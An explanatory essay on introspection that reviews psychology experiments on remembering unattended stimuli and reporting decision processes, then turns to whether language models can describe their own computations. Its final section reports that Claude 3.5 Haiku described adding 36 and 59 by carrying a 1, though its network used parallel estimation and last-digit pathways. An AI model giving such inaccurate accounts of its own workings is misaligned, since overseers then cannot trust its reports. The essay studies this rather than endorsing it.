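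Perez and Long also warn that training a model to report a state might create or change that state. This matters particularly for processes the agent never explicitly represented. Suppose a coach drills the shopper until they can report "price 0.7, quality 0.3". The shopper might learn to detect how they already choose, or start following the numbers. If they follow the numbers, the report is accurate only because the process is now explicitly represented, and it is poor evidence of how they chose before. Comparing their choices before and after the coaching would show whether the weights had changed, but not whether the shopper had started to consult them.

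## How much of an unattended stimulus can be recovered later

If the shopper really remembers a red sticker they never noticed, information about it must have survived until the friend asked. Psychologists have measured how much people retain about things they did not attend to, or did not expect to report. Most of these experiments use letters, lines or sounds and question people within seconds.

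### Sperling's letters

People who glimpse an array of letters often insist that they saw more than they can name. They may be right, because the rest could fade while they are reporting the first few. In *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, Sperling (1960) avoided this problem by asking people to report only part of the array and estimating from that how much they had seen, just as a school exam estimates how much students know by testing part of the syllabus.

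Five trained participants saw three rows of four letters and numerals for a twentieth of a second. When they tried to write down all twelve symbols, they got 4.3 right on average. When a tone picked out a single row just as the display disappeared, they got just over three of its four symbols right. They could not predict the tone, so Sperling treated the chosen row as a random sample of the display and multiplied by the number of rows:

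3.03 symbols per row × 3 rows ≈ 9.1 symbols available

Participants had about 76% of the 12-symbol display available to report, more than twice as much as they could give in a full report. But when the tone came a second late, they got only 38% of the row right, which implies about 4.6 available symbols (0.38 × 12), hardly more than in a full report.

### What a late cue does

The multiplication assumes that the tone only selects from information the participants already had. In *Perception and Iconic Memory*, Phillips objects to relying on this assumption to count how many letters people *experienced*. If someone names three letters from the top row after a high tone, Phillips accepts that they experienced those three. But adding three from the middle row requires that they would have experienced the same middle-row letters whichever tone had sounded.

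That seems safe, because the display had gone before the tone began. Phillips replies that later events can change how people experience earlier ones. In one experiment, people briefly saw a tilted line, followed by the picture that looks like either a vase or two faces. The picture could make the tilt harder to report even when it appeared 600 milliseconds after the line. Phillips (2011), in *Attention and Iconic Memory*, also describes patients with a restricted blood supply to the hearing centres of the brain. One of them might hear a 400-millisecond burst of sound as noise, but a 500-millisecond burst as a tone from the very beginning. Similarly, Sperling's high tone might have caused people to experience the top row in detail, and a different tone might have done the same for another row.

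Phillips grants that information about at least nine symbols persists somewhere in the brain. The disagreement is about whether it was conscious before the tone. This affects whether the participants were *remembering* the letters, because Openshaw's previous awareness condition requires that they were already aware of them. If Phillips is right and unconscious awareness doesn't count, they were having a delayed experience rather than remembering an earlier one, though their answers would be just as accurate either way.

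Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016), in *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, tested late cues with a single object so that the task would not exceed participants' memory capacity. A very faint striped patch appeared on the left or right for 50 milliseconds. As a cue, a circle on one side dimmed briefly, shortly before the patch appeared or 100 or 400 milliseconds after. Participants then rotated a second patch to match the stripes they had seen.

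A cue might help people see the patch at all, or help them remember it more precisely. To separate these effects, Thibault and colleagues assumed that people guess with probability *g*, making every error equally likely, and otherwise give answers that cluster around the true angle. Without a cue, *g* was about 45%. People guessed less often after a late cue on the correct side than after one on the wrong side, though the benefit was smaller at 400 milliseconds than at 100. The spread of the other answers did not change significantly. The researchers conclude that the cue made people conscious of patches they would otherwise have missed, and that the same might happen in Sperling's task.

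This supports Phillips, but it doesn't rule out forgetting. Participants had to wait at least half a second before answering, so some might have seen the patch and then forgotten it completely unless the cue drew their attention back to it. The analysis can distinguish a memory that blurs from one that is either there or not, but it can't tell a patch someone never saw from one they saw and completely forgot.

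Either way, these cues work only under narrow conditions. In *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception*, Szaszkó, Stolte and colleagues (2024) found that people relied on late cues more when the target was harder to see. In *Retro-cue alerting effects on conscious perception across different levels of target visibility*, Rodríguez-San Esteban, Capizzi and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier study in which a cue helped after 150 milliseconds but did little or nothing after 450. They also note that every behavioural benefit they know of involved some information about location. A friend who asks about a sticker days later also gives a cue, but the shopper would need a much more durable trace to use it.

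### A noise that people hear only when it stops

Ignoring the hum of a refrigerator is closer to the shopper's situation, because people can do it for a long time. Amir, Assaf and colleagues (2023) recreated this in the laboratory in *Experiencing without knowing?*. Participants listened to a mixture of sounds, such as a cat, a siren and a steady tone, while answering questions about what they could hear. Two thirds of the trials also included a quiet hiss. The other sounds stopped one by one until only the hiss was left, and the researchers asked, "Do you hear something?" Then the hiss stopped too, and they asked whether anything had changed. Finally, they played two hisses and asked which one had been playing earlier.

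On about 12% of the trials with a hiss, people denied hearing anything and then noticed the hiss stop. The main analysis included the 40 of 103 participants who did this at least four times. On these trials, they had about a 71% chance of picking the right hiss, compared with about 82% when they had heard it all along.

People might have identified the hiss by hearing only its last instant, when its end drew their attention. To check, the researchers played other participants a tone followed by 30 to 50 milliseconds of hiss, and concluded that a response to the ending could not fully explain the main result. This does not fully answer Phillips's objection, because the silence might work like Sperling's tone and make people conscious of a longer stretch of sound that they had not been experiencing. But identifying a sound they had just denied hearing is enough for an accurate report.

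### Forgetting what was attended

People often can't report a feature of something they have just attended to, though this should be easier than recovering something they ignored. Chen, Swan and Wyble (2015), in *Prolonged focal attention without binding*, showed 60 students videos of actors passing two balls of different colours and asked them to count the passes of one ball. After the 32nd video, when the students were used to the task, the researchers unexpectedly asked which of four colours that ball had been. Although the students had just been watching it for several seconds or more, 22 of the 60 (37%) got it wrong. On the next video, when they could expect the question, 17% got it wrong. A second experiment found a similar drop, from 32% to 7%.

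Of the 22 students who were wrong, 16 gave the colour of the other ball, more than chance would predict. A few had probably followed the wrong ball, but the pattern remained when the researchers allowed for this and combined both experiments. Chen and colleagues suggest that the colours were active in long-term memory, but that the students had not linked them to particular balls. Similarly, a shopper might remember a red sticker but think it was on option A when it was on B.

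What people expect to be asked seems to matter a great deal. When the surprise question came after the first video, only 4 of 20 students got the colour wrong, the same number as on the next video. People apparently learn over many trials which details they will not need. *Neural dissociation of attention and working memory through inhibitory control* describes a brain-imaging version of the experiment that used faces, and attributes the result to people actively keeping what they have attended to out of working memory.

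The students did not need the colour to follow the ball, but this failure, called attribute amnesia, also affects features that people have to use. *Children exhibit superior memory for attended but outdated information compared to adults* describes a standard design, in which participants find the one letter among three numerals and report where it was. After 11 trials, the researchers ask which letter it was. Participants must have processed the letter enough to tell it from a numeral, yet adults often cannot name it. Children of about six do better, perhaps because they are worse at discarding information they no longer need.

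This is evidence against the idea that people can remember the steps of a decision because they needed them. A shopper may read B's price, use it to reject B, and be unable to state it a moment later. *Attribute amnesia is greatly reduced with novel stimuli* reports one limit on this effect in its title. The effect may therefore be weaker for a shopper, who faces more variety than someone who has just watched 31 similar videos. Sasin, Markov and Fougnie (2023), in *Meaningful objects avoid attribute amnesia due to incidental long-term memories*, found that when an object was meaningful, people remembered what it was but not the state it was in. For example, they could tell whether they had seen an apple pie or a pumpkin pie, but not whether it had been whole or cut.

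### Right answers from people who saw nothing

In studies of inattentional blindness, people busy with a task fail to report something in plain view, most famously a person in a gorilla suit. Researchers usually establish this by asking participants whether they noticed anything unusual. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) also asked about the object itself in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, which reports five experiments with about 25,000 people. Each person saw at most one unexpected object.

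In one experiment, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared at one side of the display for a fifth of a second. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. When the researchers told these 107 people about the line and made them choose a side, 63.6% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

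Some of these people may have noticed the line but said "no" out of caution. They might have been unsure what they saw, or worried that they would seem not to have been concentrating on the cross. The researchers measured this tendency by also questioning people who had seen no extra object. In their largest experiment with such a comparison, 71% of those who saw an object said they had noticed something, as did about 7% of those who saw none. Signal detection theory converts these proportions to *z*-scores, which are distances in standard deviations, here 0.55 and −1.45. The bias is half their sum with the sign reversed:

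−½ × (0.55 − 1.45) = 0.45

A positive value means that people lean towards "no" whether or not there was anything to see.

Caution about reporting having noticed something can't easily explain everyone's success. In another experiment, 204 people who were shown the line were highly confident that they had noticed nothing, yet they performed at a level equivalent to picking the right side about 60% of the time. But performance can also be barely above chance. When an orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted bouncing squares, those who missed it performed at a level equivalent to about 52% correct for its colour and 55% for its shape. They did no better than chance at identifying which side it had been on.

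Nartker, Phillips and their colleagues tentatively conclude that inattention reduces awareness but doesn't eliminate it. If so, the shopper could have been faintly aware of the sticker, which might satisfy Openshaw's condition. They admit that unconscious processing could also produce these results. In that case, the red line would be more like the word "butter" flashed too briefly for anyone to report.

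### Episodes hidden behind masks

In *Larger capacity for unconscious versus conscious episodic memory*, Schneider, Züst and colleagues (2021) in Bern tested whether people remember whole events they never consciously saw. They made cartoons in which five animals entered a hiding place, such as a cave, one at a time. Some stayed long enough for another to join them. Participants never saw the animals together and had to work out which ones had met from when each went in and came out. In one version, patterns of coloured pixels masked the cartoons so that participants could not consciously see them. Afterwards, participants saw pairs of animals and decided by intuition whether the two had hidden together.

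The 117 participants who saw the strongly masked cartoons were right 50.2% of the time, which is chance. With weak masks, which left the cartoons visible, the figure was 74%. The evidence for unconscious memory is that, among the 62 people who usually make decisions intuitively, correct answers were 60 milliseconds faster than incorrect ones. The difference was not significant among the others or in the group as a whole.

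The claim about larger capacity rests on how performance changed when people had to remember more cartoons. With visible cartoons, accuracy fell from 82% for one cartoon to 64% for nine. With masked cartoons, the speed difference among intuitive people did not shrink significantly. This is weak evidence of a larger capacity, because a decline in such a small effect is hard to detect. If the effect is real, it would mean that people drew inferences from premises they hadn't noticed, but it still gave them nothing they could accurately report.

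### Guessing, recalling and knowing

Jones, Pincham and colleagues (2020), in *Fleeting Perceptual Experience and the Possibility of Recalling Without Seeing*, distinguish being influenced by a stimulus from being able to say what it was. The speed difference in Bern is an example of influence. Jones and colleagues think that people can also recall something with little or no experience of it. Their participants looked for two target letters in a rapid stream of characters. When the second letter came straight after the first, participants named the second fairly accurately but rated its visibility low.

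A forced choice between two options is harder to classify, because half of all guesses are correct. If people either recognise the right answer, in a proportion *k* of cases, or guess at random, their score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. The 63.6% for the red line would then mean that 27% of people recognised its position, and the 71% for the hiss would mean recognition on 42% of trials. Nartker and colleagues would reject this all-or-nothing model and say that many people had weak evidence. On either view, someone who answered "left" would have little reason to trust the answer.

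An experimenter could do much better by pooling such answers, and could learn where the line was even though the people answering didn't know. If 101 people like these had all seen the line on the same side and answered independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

Knowledge requires belief, and someone forced to pick a side may not believe that the line was there. Even if they did, a method that is right 64% of the time would hardly justify the belief. The distracted perceiver in Lackey's case has both the belief and good grounds for it. Sperling's participants may have come closest to this, because they could name about three quarters of the symbols in a row, each from many possible symbols, but only if the tone came almost at once.

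A student who remembers blue from the video may also wrongly feel sure that the ball they were following was blue, so confidence alone would not show that a report is correct. To find out whether people can know, days later, about a sticker they did not notice, researchers would have to let them describe the shelf freely, include shelves that had no sticker, and check whether the people who were confident were usually right.

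## How well people report the processes behind their choices

The shopper may not know whether the red sticker affected the purchase, even if they remember it days later. Psychologists study what people know about such influences by changing one feature of a situation, measuring whether people then choose differently, and asking what influenced them.

### Knowing the answer but not how it came

If someone asks for your mother's maiden name, it comes to mind at once, but you probably can't say how you retrieved it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people similarly know what they judged or chose but may have little or no direct access to the process behind it. When asked about a choice, though, people usually give reasons rather than saying "it just came to me", so Nisbett and Wilson also had to explain where those reasons come from.

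Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain themselves by applying theories about what usually causes what. Someone who enjoyed a party might say it was because they liked the people there. According to Nisbett and Wilson, this person has asked themselves why people enjoy parties, and has at most checked quickly that the people they most dislike were not at this one. The explanation may well be true, because many such theories are true, but an outsider with the same theory would have given the same explanation. The position is therefore hard to refute with examples of accurate self-reports, since it already allows for them. A critic has to find people who explain themselves better than an outsider could.

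In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it, and most seemed to find the question strange.

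In an experiment published in 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together in as many ways as they could. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. They explained how they found it by saying things like "It just dawned on me," and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

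After persistent questioning, slightly under a third of Maier's participants mentioned the moving cord. Another part of the experiment suggests they weren't introspecting. Before giving the real hint, Maier showed some people a useless one, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not. People seem to have credited whichever hint fitted their theory of where the idea came from, and a twirling weight looks like a more plausible source for the idea of a swinging weight than a moving cord does.

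People also report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a documentary, in some cases while a power saw was running in the hall. The noise did not lower the students' ratings of the film, but 55% of those who had heard it said it had lowered at least one of theirs. In another study, students read a story with or without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. Most of those who read the passage said it had added to the story's emotional impact, but those who read the story without it found it just as moving.

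Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong. They also admit that they were bad at finding them, because most of the things they expected to influence people did not, and many they expected to be irrelevant did. Their own theories about what influences people were no better than their participants'.

### The outsider's explanation

To compare people's explanations with those of outsiders, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked women to read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five features of the file, including whether it said that the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each feature had influenced each rating. Observers who had never seen the file answered general questions, such as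 how much someone's attractiveness would affect their liking for that person.

The table shows how closely the readers' reports matched with the actual effects of the five features and with the observers' answers. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
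| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where it is common knowledge that grades are supposed to matter and spilled coffee is not. The observers were just as accurate about intelligence, at 0.98, and about as inaccurate as the readers about the other judgments. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups used the same theories. They propose that a correct report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer given a general description of the situation. Song and colleagues similarly require privileged access for language models.

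These figures are less decisive than they look. Each correlation compares only five averages, and critics who soon reanalysed the data argued that the data did show some introspective access. A deeper limitation is that each reader saw only one version of the file, so nobody knows how much the coffee affected any particular reader. If it made one reader like the applicant less and another like the applicant more, and each knew how it had affected them, the averages would not show that either knew more than an observer.

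### Causes that no single person could observe

The same limitation affects most of the classic studies. In one, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. On average, learning the relevant pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. So about half of the students who gave the expected answer after learning a pair would probably have given it anyway. The experimenters could estimate this from a comparison group, but a student who said "Tide" had only their own answer. To tell whether the word pairs had influenced it, the student would have needed to know what they would have said without learning them.

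Early critics objected that it is unfair to call this a failure of introspection, because introspection is supposed to reveal what happened in a person's mind, and a difference between two groups of people did not happen in anyone's mind. Nisbett and Wilson partly agree. They grant that the things they varied may often have been necessary for a response but not sufficient, so participants may have been right that something else mattered more. A student who explained "Tide" by saying "My mother uses Tide" might have been describing a real cause, with the word "ocean" having only a smaller effect.

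The people who chose stockings could make a similar defence. Perhaps the last pair they handled did seem sheerer to them, and they chose it for that reason. "It was sheerer" would then be a fair report of the last step in the process, and what they missed was why it seemed sheerer. But this doesn't justify their denial that position had mattered. If they had no way of observing its effect, they should have been unsure whether it had one.

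### Defending a choice that nobody made

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported a more surprising failure in 2005, which they called choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked them why they had chosen it. Many people failed to notice the switch and explained a choice they had not made. Marti, Bayet and Dehaene (2015) cite this in *Subjective report of eye fixations during serial search* as clear evidence that people sometimes confabulate.

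The explanations cannot have come from a memory of choosing that face, so people can evidently give reasons without access to any process and without noticing anything wrong. It is less clear whether they do the same when nobody has tricked them. Someone holding the photograph they chose might remember being struck by the person's smile, and invent a reason only when their memory doesn't match the photograph.

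Choice blindness is also awkward for Nisbett and Wilson's view that people know the products of their mental processes, such as their choices. These people no longer knew which face they had picked. Part of their failure may therefore be forgetting, as when students who have watched a ball for several seconds cannot name its colour.

### What passes through the mind

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to the sceptics in 1980 with a theory of when verbal reports are reliable. As Marti and colleagues summarise it, people can accurately report information that they need for a task and that is either in mind now or still in short-term memory. Someone who multiplies 23 by 4 by adding 80 and 12 can report those two numbers, because they had to hold them in mind, but can't report how they knew that 4 times 3 is 12. The theory also explains why people's reports in the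 stocking study were so poor, since nobody needs to think about where a pair is lying to judge its quality.

Nisbett and Wilson could accept most of this. They agree that people can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking, and the professor may have pictured monkeys before solving Maier's problem. But they deny that the picture was the process. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to know exactly how he had retrieved his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same, but this doesn't explain how he retrieved his uncle's surname.

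Much of this disagreement seems to be about how detailed a report has to be. Someone who lists the intermediate results in the right order has said something true and useful about the process, even if they can't say how they got from each one to the next. A shopper who remembers thinking "too expensive" before putting B back has reported a step, but not the weight of 0.7 that made B seem too expensive for its quality.

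Marti and colleagues tested Ericsson and Simon's theory on a task whose steps they could record. Participants searched for a red T among green Ts and red and green Ls while a camera followed their eyes. The letters then reappeared, and participants clicked on each place they had looked, in order. Participants might have been reconstructing a typical search instead of remembering the one they had just done, so the researchers secretly showed each display twice. People's eyes take a different path the second time, so a report based on memory should fit the path from its own trial better than the path from the other trial.

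The 11 people in the analysis correctly reported some of their eye movements, missed others, and reported looking at places where their eyes had never gone. Marti and colleagues suggest that some of these errors could reflect shifts of attention without an eye movement. In those cases, participants would have correctly reported where their attention went but mistaken it for where they looked. Eye tracking can't confirm this explanation.

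Earlier experiments by some of the same researchers found that people estimate their own response times well when they do one task. When they do two in quick succession, the second response slows down, but they don't notice the delay. Marti and colleagues propose that the second task has to wait for access to a central store, and that people can report only what is in that store.

### Counting the items in a search

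Gabriel Reyes and Jérôme Sackur tested whether people can tell one kind of mental search from another. In *Introspection during visual search* (2014), they compared a search in which the target stands out immediately with one in which people have to look for a combination of features. After each trial, participants estimated how many items they had scanned. The researchers also accounted for response times and eye movements, because someone who notices that they took a long time could infer that they had scanned many items.

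Reyes and Sackur (2018), in *Introspection during short-term memory scanning*, applied the method to memory, where there are no eye movements to observe. Eighteen people saw six consonants one after another, then two of the six together, and decided which of the two had come later. Earlier research suggests that people do this by searching the list backwards until they reach one of the two letters. The participants then marked how many letters they had scanned, on a scale from "no item" to "all items".

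Participants in Reyes and Sackur's study reported scanning fewer letters when the correct one was nearer the end, as they should if they were scanning backwards. Much of this pattern could have come from noticing how quickly they had answered. The reported number fell by 0.41 units on the scale for each place nearer the end, but by only 0.13 once Reyes and Sackur had allowed for response time. The researchers take the remaining effect as a sign that participants were monitoring the scan itself.

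Better evidence comes from a second group, who were instead asked which of two letters had been in the list. Most researchers think people do this by checking all the letters in memory at once, so there should be no scan to report. For lists of four or six letters, participants reported about the same number wherever the letter had been, except when it was last. In a third experiment, 13 people switched unpredictably between the two tasks. They answered faster for later letters in both, but the number they reported depended on the letter's place only in the task that requires scanning. They can't have based their reports on speed alone, because then the number would have depended on the letter's place in both tasks.

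Reyes and Sackur also checked whether people answered the question about scanning by going through the list again. If they had, their answers should have taken longer for earlier letters, but they didn't. People may instead have inferred the answer from the letter's position. Someone who has just worked out that R came later than K may already have a rough idea of where R was, and can reason that they didn't have to go back far. In the other task, they don't need to know where the letter was and may have no idea. The experiments do not meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard because they had no observers who knew the letter's position and guessed how many items the participant had scanned.

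In *Introspective access to implicit shifts of attention*, Reyes and Sackur (2017) flashed a barely visible cue just before a visual search display. The cue was meant to guide people's attention without their noticing. If people don't know about the cue, they can't base their reports on a theory about its effect. Yet their reports of how complex the search had been depended partly on how their attention had been guided. Similarly, a shopper might report how a red sticker affected their search of a shelf without being able to report the sticker itself.

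People can also know a lot about how they search without monitoring any particular search. In *Internal models of visual search are rich, person-specific, and mostly accurate*, participants estimated in advance how long they would take to find targets in unfamiliar displays. They correctly expected to take longer when there were more items or when a combination of features defined the target, and their estimates fitted their own search times better than they fitted other people's. This sounds like the self-model that Mazor describes, which would let people describe their searches more accurately than an observer with only general theories could, even if they had no access to the search they had just finished.

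### A hundred choices each

Morris and colleagues avoided the problem with group averages by having each person make enough choices to show how that person chose. In each study, about 300 people each made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films. A table described each option on nine attributes, such as a home's size or a film's plot. Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute, and the researchers compared these ratings with the weights that best explained their choices. Plunkett and colleagues later ran a similar test on language models.

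The average correlation between the weights a person reported and those fitted to their choices was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. For films, it was 0.57. Without the people who had used a single attribute, and so only had to name it, the figures were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Before learning the results, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes, and only three had predicted 0.80 or higher.

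The observers who saw all of a chooser's choices averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, although they were paid for accuracy and the choosers were not. Inference could therefore explain a large part of the choosers' accuracy for homes, but the choosers still did clearly better. Nisbett and Wilson said this kind of result would be evidence of awareness. This test was stricter than theirs, because their observers had only a general description to work from.

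An accurate report of a weight might still be a report of a preference, though, and even Nisbett and Wilson thought that people know their own evaluations better than observers do. Morris and colleagues' other question was more clearly about process. They described three shortcuts and asked participants whether they had used each one:

- choosing on a single attribute
- giving equal weight to every attribute they considered
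- noting only which option was better on an attribute, and not by how much

Between 35% and 47% of participants identified the whole combination correctly, compared with 17% expected from guessing. Participants were 24% to 35% more likely than observers to get it right. So people seem to know something about how they combine attributes as well as which ones they care about, but more than half made at least one mistake in describing their method.

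Something other than introspection may explain the choosers' advantage. They might have remembered choosing a home in real life, or had theories about themselves that a stranger wouldn't share, such as "I would hate a small home". Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate, and neither were observers who resembled the chooser in age, background and so on. But the choosers could also have used information that the observers lacked, by imagining a few more choices when asked, as the shopper did, or by remembering inner speech such as "too much traffic", which Carruthers would count as evidence that people use to interpret themselves.

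Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh attributes in ways that are hard to predict, and Morris and colleagues suggest testing whether people's reports change to match. If they did, neither old memories nor people's theories about themselves could easily explain it. The cues would serve the same purpose for weights as Reyes and Sackur's barely visible cue. Imagined choices could still explain the result if the cue's effect lasted long enough.

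It is also unclear how far the result applies outside the laboratory. Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes, and then rank the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that their choices suggested mattered most, hardly more than the 11% expected by chance. Part of the difference may be statistical, since 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed they needed many. But people may also have less insight into how they choose food, which is often habitual, than into how they choose homes from a table.

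The stocking study and the study of homes are compatible. Morris and colleagues asked participants about the attributes they had listed for them, but not about the order of the options, which they had shuffled. Someone could have reported exactly how much they cared about size while also favouring whichever home was on the right, and been as surprised to learn this as the participants in the stocking study. The shopper may likewise know that price matters more to them than quality but not know that the sticker influenced them.

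### Inattention to one's own thinking

Nisbett and Wilson's studies showed that people's access to these processes, if they had any, was not enough for accurate answers to questions asked seconds or minutes later. They noted that this did not mean people could *never* report the processes, because they had not interrupted people in the middle of a choice, warned them to watch their thinking or coached them in introspection.

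Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, proposes that people often have introspective access to the processes behind their choices but don't use it. People who miss the gorilla in studies of inattentional blindness would see it easily if they attended to it. Morris thinks people miss events in their own minds in the same way, and calls this internal inattentional blindness. As with the gorilla, the missed events might be unconscious, or faintly conscious and quickly forgotten, and the hypothesis is meant to hold in either case.

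If you use the availability heuristic, you might estimate how common murder is by how easily examples come to mind. Morris expects that you could become aware of thinking of the examples and of sensing how easily they come. You probably couldn't become aware of the operations that retrieve each example from memory, however hard you attended. The hypothesis therefore implies that some of the failures Nisbett and Wilson described are more like missing the gorilla, which people could have noticed, than like being unable to see ultraviolet light. It does not imply that people could observe everything their minds do.

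The main prediction is that people will report a process more accurately if they attend to it while it is happening, but a simple prompt may not be enough. Telling someone to look for a gorilla works at once, but the events behind a choice are faint and may last only a fraction of a second, and people have to watch for them while also making the choice. People asked to introspect also tend to slip back into explaining and justifying themselves. Morris therefore expects that many people would need training. This makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a failed experiment could always mean the training was too short.

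A successful experiment could also be misleading, because people may report a process correctly without having observed it. Someone who reads about the availability heuristic, for example, may start to report correctly that they use it. A good test therefore has to direct people's attention to a process without teaching them a theory about it. Morris suggests using the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like things because they have encountered them before. People usually deny that familiarity influenced them and point to another quality of the thing. If attending to their own reactions helped them report when familiarity had influenced them and when it hadn't, better theories would be a less likely explanation for the improvement.

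Morris found very few direct tests, and the existing evidence varies in quality. Therapists and meditation teachers often say their clients learn to notice thoughts they had been missing, but the accuracy of clients' reports about themselves is what needs testing. Experiments on implicit attitudes, the automatic reactions that psychologists measure with timed sorting tasks, are more useful. Adam Hahn and colleagues found that people told to attend to these reactions could predict their scores on such a task fairly accurately. Attending to the reactions also brought people's stated attitudes closer to their scores. However, the reactions are products of a process, and people can notice a twinge of dislike without knowing what produced it.

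In another experiment, people judged what they saw, rated their confidence and received feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The match improved, even on a memory task they had not trained on. That suggests a general skill, but they may have become better at inferring their accuracy from clues such as how long they took to answer.

Guided interviews come closest to the training Morris has in mind. An interviewer may spend half an hour helping someone describe a single moment of experience, steering them away from explanations and back to what happened. People interviewed this way are less prone to choice blindness, which is encouraging because choice blindness is one of the sceptics' best examples. But an interview about choosing a face also gives people a reason to think harder about the face, which might help them notice a switch even if they learned nothing about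 why they chose it.

Morris and colleagues told their participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. This instruction may be one reason they did so much better than Nisbett and Wilson's participants, but everyone in the study received it, so the study can't show whether it helped. Participants' accuracy varied widely, from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and neither a standard test of attention nor people's own ratings of their self-insight predicted who would do well. However, the test measured attention to things on a screen, which may be a different ability from attention to one's own thinking.

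Even if Morris is right, people can notice only what occurs in their thinking. The hypothesis concerns mental events in which people form representations or turn them into others. A shopper who watched their own thinking might notice that they looked at the price tags first, or that they felt a slight pull towards A when they saw the sticker. They would still have to infer the weight of 0.7, but training might help them notice more of these pulls to use as evidence.

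## Whether language models can describe rules and computations they never spelled out

Psychologists can't watch the steps of a shopper's decision, so they estimate them from choices, response times and eye movements. Researchers who study a language model can record every activation and, with effort, work out how the model reached an answer. They can then compare the model's description of a computation with the computation itself. So far, some of these descriptions have been accurate and others plainly wrong.

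### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They published the result in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Claude gave the right answer, 95. When they asked how it got there, it replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1", according to New Savanna's *Sabrina Hossenfelder looks at Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2025). This is the method people learn at school:

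1. Add the ones: 6 + 9 = 15. Write down 5 and carry 1.
2. Add the tens: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The answer is 95.

The network did something different. As ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic’s Claude Thinks* explains, it used two pathways in parallel, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. The method works like this:

1. Estimate the sum. Suppose the estimate is good enough to place it somewhere from 88 to 97.
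2. Find the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.
3. Combine the two. Only one number from 88 to 97 ends in 5, so the answer is 95.

This method doesn't carry a 1. The last-digit pathway doesn't have to detect that 6 + 9 is more than ten, because the estimate already covers the whole sum.

ByteByteGo attributes the false report to Claude having learned to do arithmetic separately from learning to explain it. Claude learned the explanation from text in which people describe carrying, whereas the two pathways developed during training without anyone teaching them. If so, Claude was like the shopper who guesses from common opinion. It would presumably have given the same explanation whichever method it had used. If a user had asked it to write out the sum column by column, it might have carried the 1, and the same explanation would have been true.

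ByteByteGo also concludes that the part of Claude that writes explanations has no access to these pathways, but one false report is not enough to show this. Claude may have taken the question as a request to explain addition, or it may have had some access that it didn't use, as Morris suggests people often do. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Scientific American that people may not know how they do mental arithmetic either. But someone who carried a 1 would probably remember it, because they had to keep it in mind. Claude had a comparable intermediate result, an estimate of the sum, but its explanation left this out.

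### Naming a tendency from examples

Models describe their tendencies better than the steps of their calculations. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of choices that followed a broad tendency, such as seeking or avoiding risk. Suppose each example offers a guaranteed $50 or a 50% chance of $120, and the answer is always to gamble. None of the examples includes a statement that the model likes risk. Yet Plunkett and colleagues report that when Betley's team asked the fine-tuned models about themselves, with no examples in the conversation, the models described their new tendencies with significant accuracy.

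A general belief about AI assistants can't explain why a model trained to gamble and a model trained to play safe describe themselves differently, because it would lead both to give the same answer. But a report of a broad tendency has few ways to be wrong. Fine-tuning on gambles might make a model favour anything bold, including the word "bold" when it describes itself. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether these reports come from introspective access or a side effect of the fine-tuning, as they do for their own results.

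### Attribute weights before and after training

To make accurate reports harder to produce by accident, Plunkett and colleagues gave their imaginary agents random weights from −100 to +100, so an agent such as Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. They then had the fine-tuned models make 50 new choices for each agent and calculated the weights that best explained those choices. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well but not perfectly.

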